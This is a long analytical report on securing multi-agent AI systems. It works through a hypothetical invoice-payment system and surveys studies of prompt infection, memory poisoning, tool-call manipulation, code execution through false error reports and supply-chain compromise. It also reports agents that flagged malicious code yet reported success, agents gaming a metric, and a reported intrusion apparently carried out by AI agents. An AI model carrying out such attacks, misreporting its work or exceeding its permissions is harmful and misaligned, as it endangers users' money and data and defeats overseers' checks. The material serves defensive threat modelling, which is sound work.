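Some hostile instructions also copy themselves from agent to agent. Two 2024 studies, *Agent Smith* and *Prompt Infection*, demonstrated this, and Yang and colleagues describe later research that extended the work. Experiments with different network layouts showed that the connections between agents affect how far an instruction spreads, and work on memory showed that shared state affects how long it lasts. *AgentWorm* traced the spread through messages and stored state to the agents' actions. *When Child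 Inherits* examined agents that inherit memory or authority from the agent that created them. Both studies are among the review's more tentative evidence.

These studies are hard to turn into an attack success rate for current systems. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Thirteen calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different events, so 60% in one study may not mean the same as 60% in another. A single overall rate also doesn't distinguish an attack that stops at the first agent from one that spreads through several before being blocked. For 21 of the works, a comparison with a single agent would have shown whether interaction made the attack worse, but only six included one.

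Few of the studies can show which event caused the next, either. Twenty of the 44 recorded full runs, but Yang and colleagues found only one, *Agent-BOM*, that reported an explicit graph of how events depended on each other. An investigator at the invoice company would need such a graph to trace the April payment back to the March note.

### What the controls cost

Guides recommend labelling each entry with its origin, separating memories, letting entries expire and restricting who can write. Microsoft acknowledges that a memory system has to balance security and privacy against capability and personalisation, but it gives no measurements of how much its controls reduce usefulness. The reductions below are therefore estimates from the invoice example.

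Microsoft recommends saving an item only if it reflects what the user legitimately wants and has a clear record of where it came from. In the invoice system, the March entry would carry the label "supplier's note, unconfirmed", and the agents would have to keep that label in every summary. A summary that draws on several sources should take the label of the least trusted one. Most of the system's information about suppliers comes from their invoices, so nearly everything in the memory would soon count as untrusted. If the payer refused to act on untrusted entries, it could use almost none of the memory for payments, but ignoring the labels would make them pointless. Labels are most useful for a few sensitive fields, with an ordinary program blocking actions based on untrusted entries. Microsoft likewise warns that instructions to the model are not a reliable security boundary. Yang and colleagues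 describe systems that attach tracking information to derived data, but add that rewriting text and leaks through hidden channels remain difficult to control.

Bryan and colleagues recommend setting trust boundaries between different types of memory and giving each component only the access it needs, especially when several agents share a store. The invoice company could put bank details in one store and the agents' working notes in another. The reader could then propose a change in the notes but could not alter the details that the payer uses. The agents would coordinate somewhat less well. If the company went further and gave each agent a private memory, the reader's warning about an unusual invoice would no longer reach the verifier, and the agents would repeat work. OWASP also recommends isolating sessions. That would have stopped the April fraud, because the March note would not have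 survived, but the system would also have lost every legitimate detail.

Expiry works better against stale data than poisoned data. To stop the April payment, the entry would have to expire in less than a month. Most suppliers bill monthly, so the system would also lose their correct details before each new invoice. A one-year limit would be practical and would remove some outdated accounts, but it would not stop this attack. If the system replaced an expired number with whatever the next invoice contained, attackers could insert a false number each time one expired. Microsoft recommends checking an entry for freshness, relevance and tampering each time an agent retrieves it. This is more flexible than a fixed date, but it slows every lookup and needs a trustworthy source to check against.

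Restricting write permission deals with the March note most directly. Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside authentication or validation for every change to the memory. This would end the automatic learning that makes memory attractive, and reviewers flooded with requests could start approving them without reading. Microsoft also notes that memory changes usually happen separately from the user's interactions with the system, when nobody may be there to approve them. Checking only changes to bank details would add little work, since suppliers rarely change their accounts.

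Microsoft also checks what its own assistant writes to memory. Classifiers look for prompt injection and remove it, and a second check compares explicit memory writes with the user's intent. Both would probably work better against the instruction in the email test than against the March note, because a new account number contains no command and recording supplier details is part of the reader's job.

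OWASP recommends keeping snapshots of the memory so that, if a bad entry gets through, a team can examine the memory and roll it back. Returning to the February snapshot would restore the supplier's old account, but it would also erase every genuine update since then. It would not recover the April payment or correct any summaries and other records that the agents had based on the false number. Yang and colleagues warn that stopping the spread is not the same as recovery, and found that researchers had tested recovery less directly than prevention and containment. A log of every change and its source would let the company remove only the affected entries, but the log would contain sensitive data that the company would have to protect.

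The simplest sound safeguard for the invoice system is probably a separate record of bank details that the agents can read but not change. An employee would update it only after calling the supplier on a phone number already on file. The verifier would then have the independent source it lacked, and the agents could keep a shared memory for everything else. New suppliers would wait longer for their first payment, and an employee who made the call carelessly could still enter the attacker's account number.

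## Tool use, code execution and the supply chain

A protected record of bank details gives the verifier a reliable account number to check against, but money moves only when the payer calls the bank tool. An attacker who can influence that call, or the software that makes it, may not need to alter the record.

### How a model's choice becomes a payment

A language model produces only text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that text into a tool call, in five steps.

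| Step | In the invoice system | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The bank tool's server describes each function and its inputs to the payer's model. | Supply a misleading description, so that the agent calls a function under false assumptions. |
| Choice | The model picks the function that sends a payment. | Add a hostile tool that resembles a legitimate one, or plant text that steers the choice. |
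| Arguments | The model fills in the amount, the currency and the account. | Change one value and leave the rest of the call normal. |
| Credentials | The software attaches the payer's key, and the bank checks it. | Benefit from rights that the payer has and the attacker lacks. |
| Result | The bank returns a confirmation or an error, which the model reads before its next step. | Return false information or hidden instructions. |

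Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, express much of this process in two equations:

O = F(P)

R = ρ(r(S, U, T), O)

The model reasons (r) over its standing instructions S, the user's request U and the available tools T and selects a function F with parameters P. The function returns output O, which the model combines (ρ) with its reasoning to produce the response R. An attacker can target any of S, U, T, F, P, O and R. The notation has no symbol for the credential used to call the function, although that credential largely determines how much damage a bad call can do.

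In one example, a banking agent's standing instructions limit transfers to $10,000. An attacker could tell the model to ignore the limit, or add a parameter to the tool call that overrides it. The invoice company should therefore enforce its own $10,000 rule in the software in front of the bank tool, where text given to the model cannot change it.

Attacks that change a tool call's arguments are hard to spot because the agent still calls the right function with a valid credential. In a scenario from OWASP, an attacker gets a booking agent to reserve 500 seats instead of one. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports tests on legal work in which planted text changed the recipient of confidential emails. The attack succeeded in up to 88.2% of cases with GPT-5.2.

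### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. In OWASP's example, a user asks an agent with database access for records the user has no right to see. The agent sends the query, and the database checks the agent's rights and returns the records. The login and the database both work correctly, but nothing checks whether the user is entitled to the data.

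This differs from credential theft because the attacker never holds the key. Replacing the key would not help, since the agent would misuse the new one in the same way.

The usual remedy is to check the rights of whoever made the request. OWASP recommends limiting an agent's rights when it acts for a user and confirming that the user may perform the action. This would protect the database but not the invoice system, where the company itself requests the payment and is entitled to make it. The attacker has only written text that the reader processed. The company therefore needs to check where each argument in the call came from, as well as who requested the call.

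In a multi-agent system, the agent that an attacker tricks may have no dangerous permissions of its own. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) points out that agents trust each other to report their work accurately. An agent that reads a hostile web page can pass on the attacker's request as its own status report. A coordinating agent then accepts the report and assigns the harmful step to an agent with permission to carry it out.

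### Code execution in agent frameworks

Triedman and colleagues tested this attack on three frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with few changes to their default settings. The user made a harmless request, such as a question about a web page or file. That content included a false error report that led the agents to run hostile code. In a real attack, the code would have given an outsider control of the computer, but the researchers had the executing agent record the attempt instead.

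Averaged across the models, the main web attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the framework and how it coordinated the agents. One combination succeeded in every run. Three older prompt-injection templates almost never worked, and GPT-4o never ran the code when the user directly asked it to. The averages are only approximate. When AutoGen's agents took fixed turns, the table lists an average of 58%, but its rates for the four models average about 77%.

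Safe behaviour by one agent did not always protect the rest. A refusal protects the system only if the other agents are told about it and cannot work around it. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, so the file-reading agent wrote it, with a comment saying that nobody should run it, and a third agent then ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent marked the code as malicious but reported success to the coordinator.

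These tests used versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old. Later studies used newer models but measured different attacks, so they do not show how the original rates have changed. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) describes code execution through hostile tools in two coding assistants, one running GPT-5 and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5. These selected cases show that the attack was possible, but not how often it worked.

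*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* gives rates for indirect injection in legal tasks. They range from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2, so the choice of model matters a great deal. An open model, OSS-120B, had a lower rate than the GPT models (30.9%) because it often missed the planted text, so a low rate is not always a sign of good judgement.

### When every call is permitted

Tool chaining can work even when an agent cannot run code. The agent makes several calls that are each within its permissions but cause harm in combination. OWASP describes a customer-service agent that is allowed to look up customer records and send email. An attacker gets it to extract the records of high-value customers and email them out. Each call would pass a check on its own, because the harm comes from moving data from the first tool to the second.

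When one agent makes both calls, a monitor can find the whole sequence in one place. In a team, one agent may build the arguments and another execute them, without either seeing the full chain. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of seven, using the same web tasks, tools and models. It tests both with ordinary instructions, with added security instructions, and with a planning step before each task.

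The first attack used a fake login page to request the user's stored password. In the second, a malicious forum post disguised the theft of the user's session data (which keeps the user logged in) as a fix for a checkout error. The third tried to trap two agents in a loop of delegating to each other, which is impossible with a single agent. The table gives the success rates for all three sets of instructions combined.

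| Model | Password theft: team / single agent | Session theft: team / single agent | Delegation loop: team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 75% / 53% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 97% | 58% / 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% / 100% | 47% / 75% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% / 11% | 67% / 58% | 50% |

The session theft shows how a team of agents can lose track of which data is sensitive. The file agent saved the session data and returned control to the agent that had assigned the task. When the file agent later received the task of uploading the file, it no longer had the information that the file contained secrets.

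GPT-5.2 was safer as a team in that test, but partly by accident. Malla and Siby examined 26 failed attacks on the GPT teams, and in 22 of them an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a necessary tool. The same mistake would also stop legitimate work. Warnings were not a reliable safeguard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the session attack in 94% of runs but lost the data in 32%, so it must have done both in some runs.

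Each figure for a team or a single agent comes from 36 runs, and the specialists in the team could delegate directly to one another. A system with a central planner, such as the invoice example, might behave differently. The results still show that splitting work among agents can remove resistance that the same model has when it works alone.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe an attack in which the attacker divides a harmful task among agents built on different models, so that each part looks acceptable to the agent that receives it. They judge that OWASP's guide does not cover this. That is a little strict, since OWASP's entry on tool misuse mentions the added risk when agents delegate execution to others, but none of its scenarios involves splitting a task this way.

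A real intrusion in July 2026 involved a longer chain of steps against Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attack combined weaknesses at several organisations. It used exposed credentials, outside accounts and another customer's computing environment, then used hostile dataset settings to run code on one of Hugging Face's production systems. Investigators found no tampered models, datasets or software packages in public circulation. Unlike the permitted calls in OWASP's example, several of these steps were break-ins, but each organisation's logs would probably have recorded only part of the attack.

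### Loops and exhausted resources

The delegation loop in Malla and Siby's tests attacks availability. One hostile website obtained the visiting agent's role, and a second used it to make another agent hand the task back. CrewAI could not resolve the circular request, so the run crashed.

Malla and Siby counted an attack as successful when this error appeared, so their success rates partly reflect how CrewAI handles delegation. A framework that tolerated circular requests might avoid the crash but let the agents keep working and run up costs. Adding security instructions cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 83% to 67% for GPT-5.2. A framework limit on how often agents can delegate a task would not depend on the model.

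OWASP treats resource exhaustion mainly under T4, resource overload. An attacker might trigger many expensive decisions at once or use up the system's quota of calls to an outside service. Scenarios under other threat numbers have the same effect: endless self-analysis under T6 (goal manipulation), floods of requests from rogue agents under T13, and floods of urgent tasks under T14. A team that searched only T4 would miss these causes.

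OWASP recommends limiting task requests for each agent session. This may not be enough in a multi-agent system, because every agent can stay below its limit while the total number of requests keeps growing. The invoice company could instead set a shared limit for each invoice and send the invoice to a person when the agents reach it.

### Function calling compared with MCP

Developers can connect an agent to tools directly or through a protocol such as MCP. With function calling, the application includes the tool definitions in its request to the model and runs the chosen function itself. With MCP, a server separate from the agent's client runs the tool.

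Gasmi and colleagues compared the two approaches using 3,250 attack scenarios and seven language models, with tools from finance and healthcare. Single attacks made up 40% of the scenarios, combined techniques 30%, and attacks chained through successive stages of the agent's work 30%. A language model judged the results, and human experts checked 300 of them.

| Type of attack | Function calling | MCP |
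|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 73.5% | 62.59% |
| Attacks on the software around the model | 87.98% | 57% |
| Attacks on the model's reasoning | 59% | 68.28% |

The separation in MCP appears to make the software harder to attack, but the extra text passing through the protocol gives an attacker more ways to influence the model. Some of the software attacks assume that the attacker can already intercept calls or alter the list of tools, which is itself a serious breach. The 88% rate therefore doesn't measure an ordinary outsider's chance of success.

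The results on combined attacks are less dependable. In one passage, the success rate against MCP falls from 60% for single attacks to 51% for combined ones. In another, single attacks succeed in 38.7% of cases and combined attacks in 67.4% to 73.8%. These figures don't show whether combining attacks works better or worse against MCP.

Gasmi and colleagues report that chained attacks succeeded 91% to 96% of the time, but this result conflicts with their own formula. They define a chain's success rate as the product of the success rates of its steps, each given that the previous one worked. Under that definition, a chain can never succeed more often than its first step. Yet in one set of function-calling tests, the success rate rose from 35% for one step to 95% for five. The longer chains may have started with easier attacks, or the judge may have counted partial successes. Either way, the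 figures do not show that adding a step to a given attack makes it more likely to work.

The study also used default settings and did not test delegation between agents. Its categories leave out some faults that need no attacker, but OWASP's multi-agent guide includes them in its MCP case. The main threats from that case would look like this in the invoice system.

- **Client impersonation:** another program poses as the payer and sends its own orders to the bank tool's server.
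- **Rogue server:** the payer connects to a false bank server, which collects payment details and returns invented confirmations.
- **Schema mismatch:** the payer and the server interpret an input differently. If the payer sends 800,000 cents and the server reads dollars, an $8,000 payment becomes $800,000.
- **Interference between clients:** the payroll department's agents share the server and use up its capacity, or the server mixes up the two departments' confirmations.

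Authentication on both sides addresses the first two problems. Avoiding schema mismatches requires an exact definition of every input, including its unit, and avoiding interference requires separate sessions and quotas for each client.

### How supply chain became an entry of its own

OWASP's first list of agentic threats relied on LLM03, the third entry in the Top 10 for LLM Applications, to cover supply-chain attacks. OWASP promised more research on how agents compound the risk, and ten months later it published two agentic supply-chain entries, T17 and ASI04.

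OWASP justifies the new entry by noting that agents run for a long time, keep state and call tools on their own. A single hostile component can therefore change an agent's behaviour and reach other agents connected to it. Checking every component before release would address much of T17, but not the run-time components that ASI04 emphasises, such as an MCP server that changes its tool descriptions after release.

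The Amazon Q incident shows the limits of digital signatures, which OWASP recommends for software components. The hostile prompt reached thousands of developers in an update from Amazon, so a signature would have been valid. It contained instructions for the assistant to return the user's computer almost to its factory state. Peer review of prompt changes, which OWASP also recommends, had a better chance of catching it. Running the assistant in an isolated environment would have limited the damage if the prompt had worked.

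Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt extend the supply-chain threat to the people who maintain open-source software. They draw on the attack on xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, in which a contributor spent years gaining the maintainer's trust before adding a back door. They expect attackers to use AI-generated messages and disinformation to manipulate or blackmail many maintainers over long periods. They rate OWASP's coverage as partial, which is reasonable because T17 describes compromised components but not pressure on the people who approve them. Signatures would not stop this attack either, because the deceived maintainer would sign the release.

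None of the invoice system's six trust boundaries covers this route. An update to the agent framework could alter all four agents without passing through an invoice, a message or the bank tool. The company should add a seventh boundary between its software suppliers and the servers that run the agents.

### Where the entries overlap

OWASP's entries for tools are defined by different features of an incident, so more than one entry can apply to the same incident. The Top 10 column gives the closest match.

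| Longer list | Top 10 | Deciding feature | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 Tool misuse | ASI02 | An agent uses a permission it has for a harmful purpose. | The payer sends $8,000 to the wrong account. |
| T3 Privilege compromise | ASI03 | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions. | The payer's login also opens the payroll accounts. |
| T4 Resource overload | None | Work or requests exceed the system's capacity. | A disputed invoice passes between agents until the call quota runs out. |
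| T11 Unexpected code execution | ASI05 | Hostile code runs. | A program hidden in an attachment runs on the company's server. |
| T17 Supply chain compromise | ASI04 | The harmful part comes from a supplier. | A framework update contains hostile instructions. |

Some of OWASP's own scenarios fit more than one category. In one tool misuse (T2) scenario, an agent runs a malicious command, which would also fit T11 (unexpected code execution). In a T11 scenario, an email agent leaks messages because of ambiguous commands, which seems closer to T2. The distinction between T2 and T3 (privilege compromise) is the most useful for a team choosing a fix. Removing an unnecessary permission can solve a T3 problem, but in a T2 case the agent may need the permission for its ordinary work. When agents inherit permissions from each other, a T3 problem can become a T2 problem, because every call then looks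 authorised.

### What least privilege blocks in the invoice system

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Suppose the developers gave the payer broad access to the bank and an email account for sending payment notices. The company could reduce its permissions like this:

| Function | Original permission | Reduced permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read balances | All company accounts | The account used for suppliers |
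| Read past payments | All payments, including payroll | None |
| Add a payee | Any bank account | None; an employee does this |
| Send a payment | Any payee; software requires a person's approval above $10,000 | Only accounts in the protected record, with the same approval rule |
| Send email | Any address | The supplier's address on file |

With the original permissions, hostile text in an invoice could lead the payer to read the payroll history and email it to an attacker. The reduced permissions block both calls. They also stop the payer from adding the attacker's account as a payee and then paying it. This last restriction matters most because the payer must be able to send money. Removing unused functions would not have stopped the hostile invoice, so the company also has to restrict where the money can go.

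A different sequence would still succeed. Suppose a dishonest supplier has a purchase order for $24,000, never delivers the goods, and sends an invoice asking for three payments of $8,000. The planner creates three assignments, and the payer makes each payment separately. The verifier finds that each payment goes to the right supplier and falls within the order. A person reviewing the full $24,000 might have asked whether the goods had arrived, but no single payment is large enough to need approval. Every call uses a permission that the payer needs, and all the money goes to an account in the protected record.

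To catch this, the software in front of the bank tool would have to add up the payments for each purchase order and request approval once the total passed $10,000. Payments to some honest suppliers would then need approval too. For a service that costs $1,000 a month under an annual order, the company would have to approve the eleventh and twelfth payments.

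## Errors that spread and checks that fail

The invoice system can also lose money when every supplier is honest. The service that costs $1,000 a month has an annual order for $12,000. In March the reader misreads its invoice as $7,000. The verifier finds enough money left in the order, and the sum is too small to need a person's approval, so the payer sends it. The reader then saves $7,000 in the long-term memory as the supplier's usual charge. When the correct invoice arrives in April, the verifier flags it because it is far below the stored figure. This is a cascading failure, in which a fault in one agent spreads to others and grows.

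### Whether accidents belong in a threat model

One view is that security concerns adversaries, so the misread invoice is a matter for whoever maintains the software. Unlike a random misreading, an attacker looks for the weakest point and changes tactics when a defence appears. A company can estimate from past records how often its agents misread invoices, but those records are little help in predicting what an attacker who has just found a new route will do. A threat model that listed every possible bug would also be too long to use. Yang and colleagues take a similar position, counting lower accuracy or drifting behaviour as a security failure only when it violates a stated protected property or boundary.

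The opposing view is that an attacker can deliberately trigger any failure that can also happen by accident. For example, the expense agent in *Case Studies* may decide identical claims differently. This would annoy an honest employee, but a dishonest one could exploit it by resubmitting a rejected claim. If a verifier rejects a false claim 80% of the time, each attempt is independent and nobody tracks rejections, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

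Accidents and attacks can also look alike from outside. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitoring system for multi-agent software, matched several attacks and ordinary hallucination to failures on a published list. Prompt injection, memory poisoning and hallucination could all make agents abandon their task, so an operator who sees that happen has to respond before knowing the cause.

An attacker can trigger such a weakness only if they have a way to reach it. A supplier, for example, can choose a confusing invoice layout but can't make the company's server drop a message. The threat model should still cover accidents, because Shostack's second question is "what can go wrong" and the company loses the same $6,000 whether or not the supplier intended the misreading. A failure belongs in the model if it breaks a rule that the company wants to protect, such as paying only what it owes.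 The team should then record whether an outsider could cause the failure at will, because if so, its past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency.

### How OWASP's documents divide these failures

OWASP does not make clear whether cascading hallucination requires an attacker. Its longer list calls T5 cascading hallucination *attacks*, and all four T5 scenarios have an attacker. But the introduction to the same list gives an example without an attacker, in which an agent mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one and later agents validate the mistake and act on it.

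| Entry | What fails | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| T5 Cascading hallucination attacks | A plausible falsehood spreads through memory, tools or other agents. | In the scenarios, yes; in the introduction, no |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A false signal passes through automated steps with growing effect. | No |
| T10 Overwhelming the human in the loop | Reviewers get more requests, or harder ones, than they can examine. | In the description, yes, although a busy month could have the same effect |
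| T15 Human manipulation | A compromised agent misleads a person who trusts it. | Yes |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation leads a person to approve something harmful. | No |
| Model inconsistency (T16 in the playbook) | The same input gets different decisions. | No |

ASI08 is broader than T5 because it also covers false signals that are not hallucinations. For example, if the bank tool wrongly reports that a payment failed, the payer may send the money again and the planner may reopen the invoice.

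Among the entries on people, T10 concerns the reviewer's limited time and attention, while T15 and ASI09 concern misplaced trust. A remedy for one problem can worsen the other. OWASP recommends giving reviewers short, AI-written explanations so that they can decide faster. In the invoice system, this would also make the approver more dependent on the agents' account of the payment, so the approver should see the original invoice beside the summary.

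Threats between people and agents were also among the less studied in the papers that Baek and colleagues selected.

### Five classes that start inside the system

Five of the threat classes that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt would add to OWASP's guide can arise without an attacker. It is most useful to distinguish them by which part of the work goes wrong first.

| Class | What goes wrong first | In the invoice system |
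|---|---|---|
| Reasoning collapse | The plan. Steps are vague or don't follow from each other. | The planner assigns "sort out this invoice", and the payer tries a bank function that doesn't exist. |
| Goal drift | The purpose. It shifts a little each time one agent delegates to another. | "Pay undisputed invoices by Friday" becomes "pay all invoices by Friday". |
| Hallucinated inference | A fact. An agent invents something and others accept it. | The reader invents a missing invoice number, and the verifier accepts it because the reader is usually right. |
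| Metric overfitting | The work. Agents satisfy the score without doing the task. | The agents write "checked against order" on every payment because a test script looks for those words. |
| Evaluation framework failures | The score. It rewards the wrong result or leaves success undefined. | The company counts every payment without a complaint as correct, so overpayments raise the score. |

The boundaries between these classes are not firm. According to Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, a hallucinated inference can trigger reasoning collapse or goal drift. Unlike reasoning collapse, goal drift can leave every step coherent. An agent whose goal has drifted to paying all invoices by Friday may plan the work perfectly, so a check for logical errors would find nothing, and only a comparison with the original instruction would reveal the change.

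Metric overfitting and flawed evaluation often occur together, because agents can exploit a score only if it differs from the real aim. But they need different fixes, since retraining or replacing the agents won't help if the score itself rewards overpayments. A verifier may also approve bad work because approval improves its own score, which is closer to collusion than to a mistake.

All five classes weaken the verifier as well as the agents it checks. The planner's instructions can give the verifier a goal that has drifted, the reader's message can give it an invented fact, and a bad score can make its failures look like successes.

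### Why a second agent may not be an independent check

Suppose the company processes 1,000 invoices and the reader misreads 5% of them, producing 50 errors. If the verifier catches 80% of those errors, it stops 40 and misses 10.

Now suppose the verifier runs on the same model as the reader, or relies on the same data, and is blind to half of the reader's errors. It misses all 25 of those. It catches 80% of the other 25, so 5 more pass. The total is 30, three times as many as before, although the verifier is as good as ever at the errors it can see. In general,

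errors that pass = N × e × [b + (1 − b)(1 − c)]

where N is the number of invoices, e the reader's error rate, b the share of errors to which the verifier is blind, and c the share it catches among the rest.

| Verification | Errors that pass |
|---|---|
| One verifier with no blind spot | 10 |
| One verifier that is blind to half of the errors | 30 |
| The same verifier, improved to catch 95% of the errors it can see | 26 |
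| Two verifiers that share the blind spot but otherwise err independently | 26 |
| Two verifiers with no blind spot that err independently | 2 |

The company would gain more from removing the blind spot than from adding another verifier or improving the existing one. One half is an assumption, and a real system could do better or worse. The company should estimate the figure by testing the verifier on a sample of the reader's real mistakes. Made-up errors, such as random changes to an amount, may not include the layouts that confuse both agents, which would make the verifier look better than it is.

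The blind spot can have several causes. Yang and colleagues list a shared model, prompt, search tool or poisoned source, and conclude that agreement between agents does not by itself show that a claim has independent support. The verifier may also receive only the figures the reader extracted, not the invoice. In that case, even a verifier built on a different model could not detect a misreading that fits the purchase order. False entries in shared memory also create the blind spot when both agents consult them.

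Two agents that start with different views can also lose their independence by talking to each other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents estimated the probability of an outcome. In one, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another, the agents criticised each other's answers, and pressure to agree suppressed a minority that was right. These individual cases don't show how often such failures happen, but they suggest that a verifier should record its own reading of an invoice before it sees anyone else's.

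### What researchers found in failed runs

The main evidence on failures without an attacker comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025). The study closely analysed records of 150 agent runs to produce a list of 14 failure modes, known as MAST. It then applied the list to 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks, with a language model assigning most of the labels. The failures fell into three categories.

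| Category | Share of failures | Examples | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task's requirements; repeating steps; losing the conversation history | The payer prepares the same payment twice. |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Failing to ask for clarification; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input | The reader doesn't mention that the amount was hard to read. |
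| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incompletely or incorrectly; stopping too early | The verifier checks the supplier but not the amount. |

These are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often a system fails. Verification has the smallest share, but that doesn't mean it matters least, because a mistake that reaches the final result has also got past whatever check the system had, even if it is labelled only by where it began. Cemri and Pan found that many verifiers made only superficial checks. Adding a check against the overall goal of the task produced a 15.6% improvement.

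The model's labels are reasonably reliable. They matched experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The exact percentages are less certain. *Maat* (2026), which proposes software for controlling multi-agent workflows, leaves out the frequencies of individual failures because they changed between revisions of the study. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) found 1,242 runs in the public data file it examined, 400 fewer than the study reports. Anyone who quotes the percentages should therefore name the version of the study.

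A later reanalysis asked how failures build up as agents pass work along. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) counted handoffs in the same data. In ChatDev, a system in which agents write software together, 62.1% of 330 runs contained misalignment between agents, and the median run had 14 handoffs. The paper models the chance of at least one such failure as

P = 1 − (1 − q)^h

where q is the chance of failure at each handoff and h is the number of handoffs. With 14 handoffs, a q of only about 6.7% gives the observed 62.1%. A system can therefore fail in most runs even though more than nine in ten handoffs succeed. The formula assumes that handoffs fail independently, which is doubtful because one misunderstanding can cause the next. The paper also had to exclude 597 runs from another framework, AG2, because 95% of their logs didn't show when one agent stopped and another began.

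Other 2026 studies suggest that noticing a mistake isn't always enough to stop it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looked at agents that each keep private information, as they would if different companies owned them. Its list of verification failures includes relying on corroboration that nobody checked and detecting a problem without that changing the outcome. In the invoice system, the verifier might write "amount looks high" in the shared log, but the payer doesn't read the log before paying, so it sends the money anyway.

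*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that can consult a stronger model. The most common errors in its failed runs were ignored input and incorrect verification. When something outside the agent triggered the consultation, agents often ignored the advice on a benchmark of programming tasks, but much less often on a second benchmark. Requiring the payer to consult the verifier would therefore not guarantee that the payer used the answer.

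The automated labels in such studies may also miss failures. *MASIF* (2026) used a language model to flag problems at individual steps in 1,828 runs, 1,048 of them from the MAST data. Two people rechecked 45 of the runs and found that the model had missed 21 problems across 11 runs. Only five of the 21 were found by both people, so human reviewers can miss problems too.

### What happens when one agent is faulty

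Studies of past failures can't show what would have happened with a different arrangement of agents. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested this directly in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. (A different Huang wrote MAESTRO.) They made one agent faulty in each of six systems, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and their tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts.

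| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent directs others, which also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | Every agent talks to every other | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The structures ranked in the same order for both models and both ways of introducing errors. This ranking is more dependable than the exact figures, since the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems. The paper also tested only two systems per structure, and these differed in other ways.

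Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same subtask. The invoice system's planner does not provide this protection, because only the reader reads the invoice, and its figure passes to the other agents as it would in a linear system. A second reader working from the original document would give the planner another figure to compare. The planner could also add to the risk. In two systems that the researchers examined more closely, errors in the agent that assigned the work did more damage than errors in the agent that carried it out.

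Errors harmed programming most, with an average drop of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation. Code that was well formed but did the wrong thing caused more harm than code with obvious syntax errors. Similarly, $7,000 in place of $1,000 is harder to notice than an amount containing a stray letter. In some cases an obvious planted error even improved the result, because another agent asked for a correction that also fixed an older mistake. But when the researchers added a comment saying that a bug had been corrected, the systems overlooked the bug.

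### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a program that stops a process automatically when a measurement passes a limit. *Case Studies* recommends automatic cut-offs of this kind for blockchain agents, and OWASP recommends suspending any process that uses more than a set amount of resources. The invoice company could stop all payments if the verifier's rejections in one day rose to three times their normal number, or hold any monthly charge more than twice the previous one. The second rule would have stopped the $7,000 payment.

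A breaker can respond only to what it measures. The 30 errors that pass the partly blind verifier cause no rejections, so they would never trip a breaker that counts rejections. The company therefore needs limits on the payments themselves. The program should calculate them from the bank's records, because the agents' memory may already contain the error.

There is little evidence for this control. *Maat* matches circuit breakers and fixed checks at handoffs to several of the MAST failures, but it describes the match as conceptual and does not claim to have solved them. The guides do not report how many errors a breaker stops or how much legitimate work it interrupts.

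### Independent verification

To limit T5, OWASP recommends validating information against several sources and rechecking AI-generated knowledge before using it in a critical decision. The arithmetic on the 1,000 invoices supports using several sources rather than approval by several agents, which helps little if those agents miss the same errors.

Verification has better experimental support than the other controls. Huang and colleagues tested two changes to Self-collaboration, a linear system for writing code. They instructed every agent to challenge the work it receives, and they added an inspector agent that reads and corrects messages. A faulty agent cut the system's score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two changes together restored it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss, the best result in the paper.

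When the researchers planted no errors in the same experiment, the two additions raised the score only from 76.2 to 76.8. The extra checks removed nearly all the damage from planted errors but few of the system's own mistakes. The remaining problems may have been too hard for the model, but a blind spot shared by the coding and checking agents would produce the same pattern. The 96.4% figure may therefore overstate how well an inspector would catch natural mistakes.

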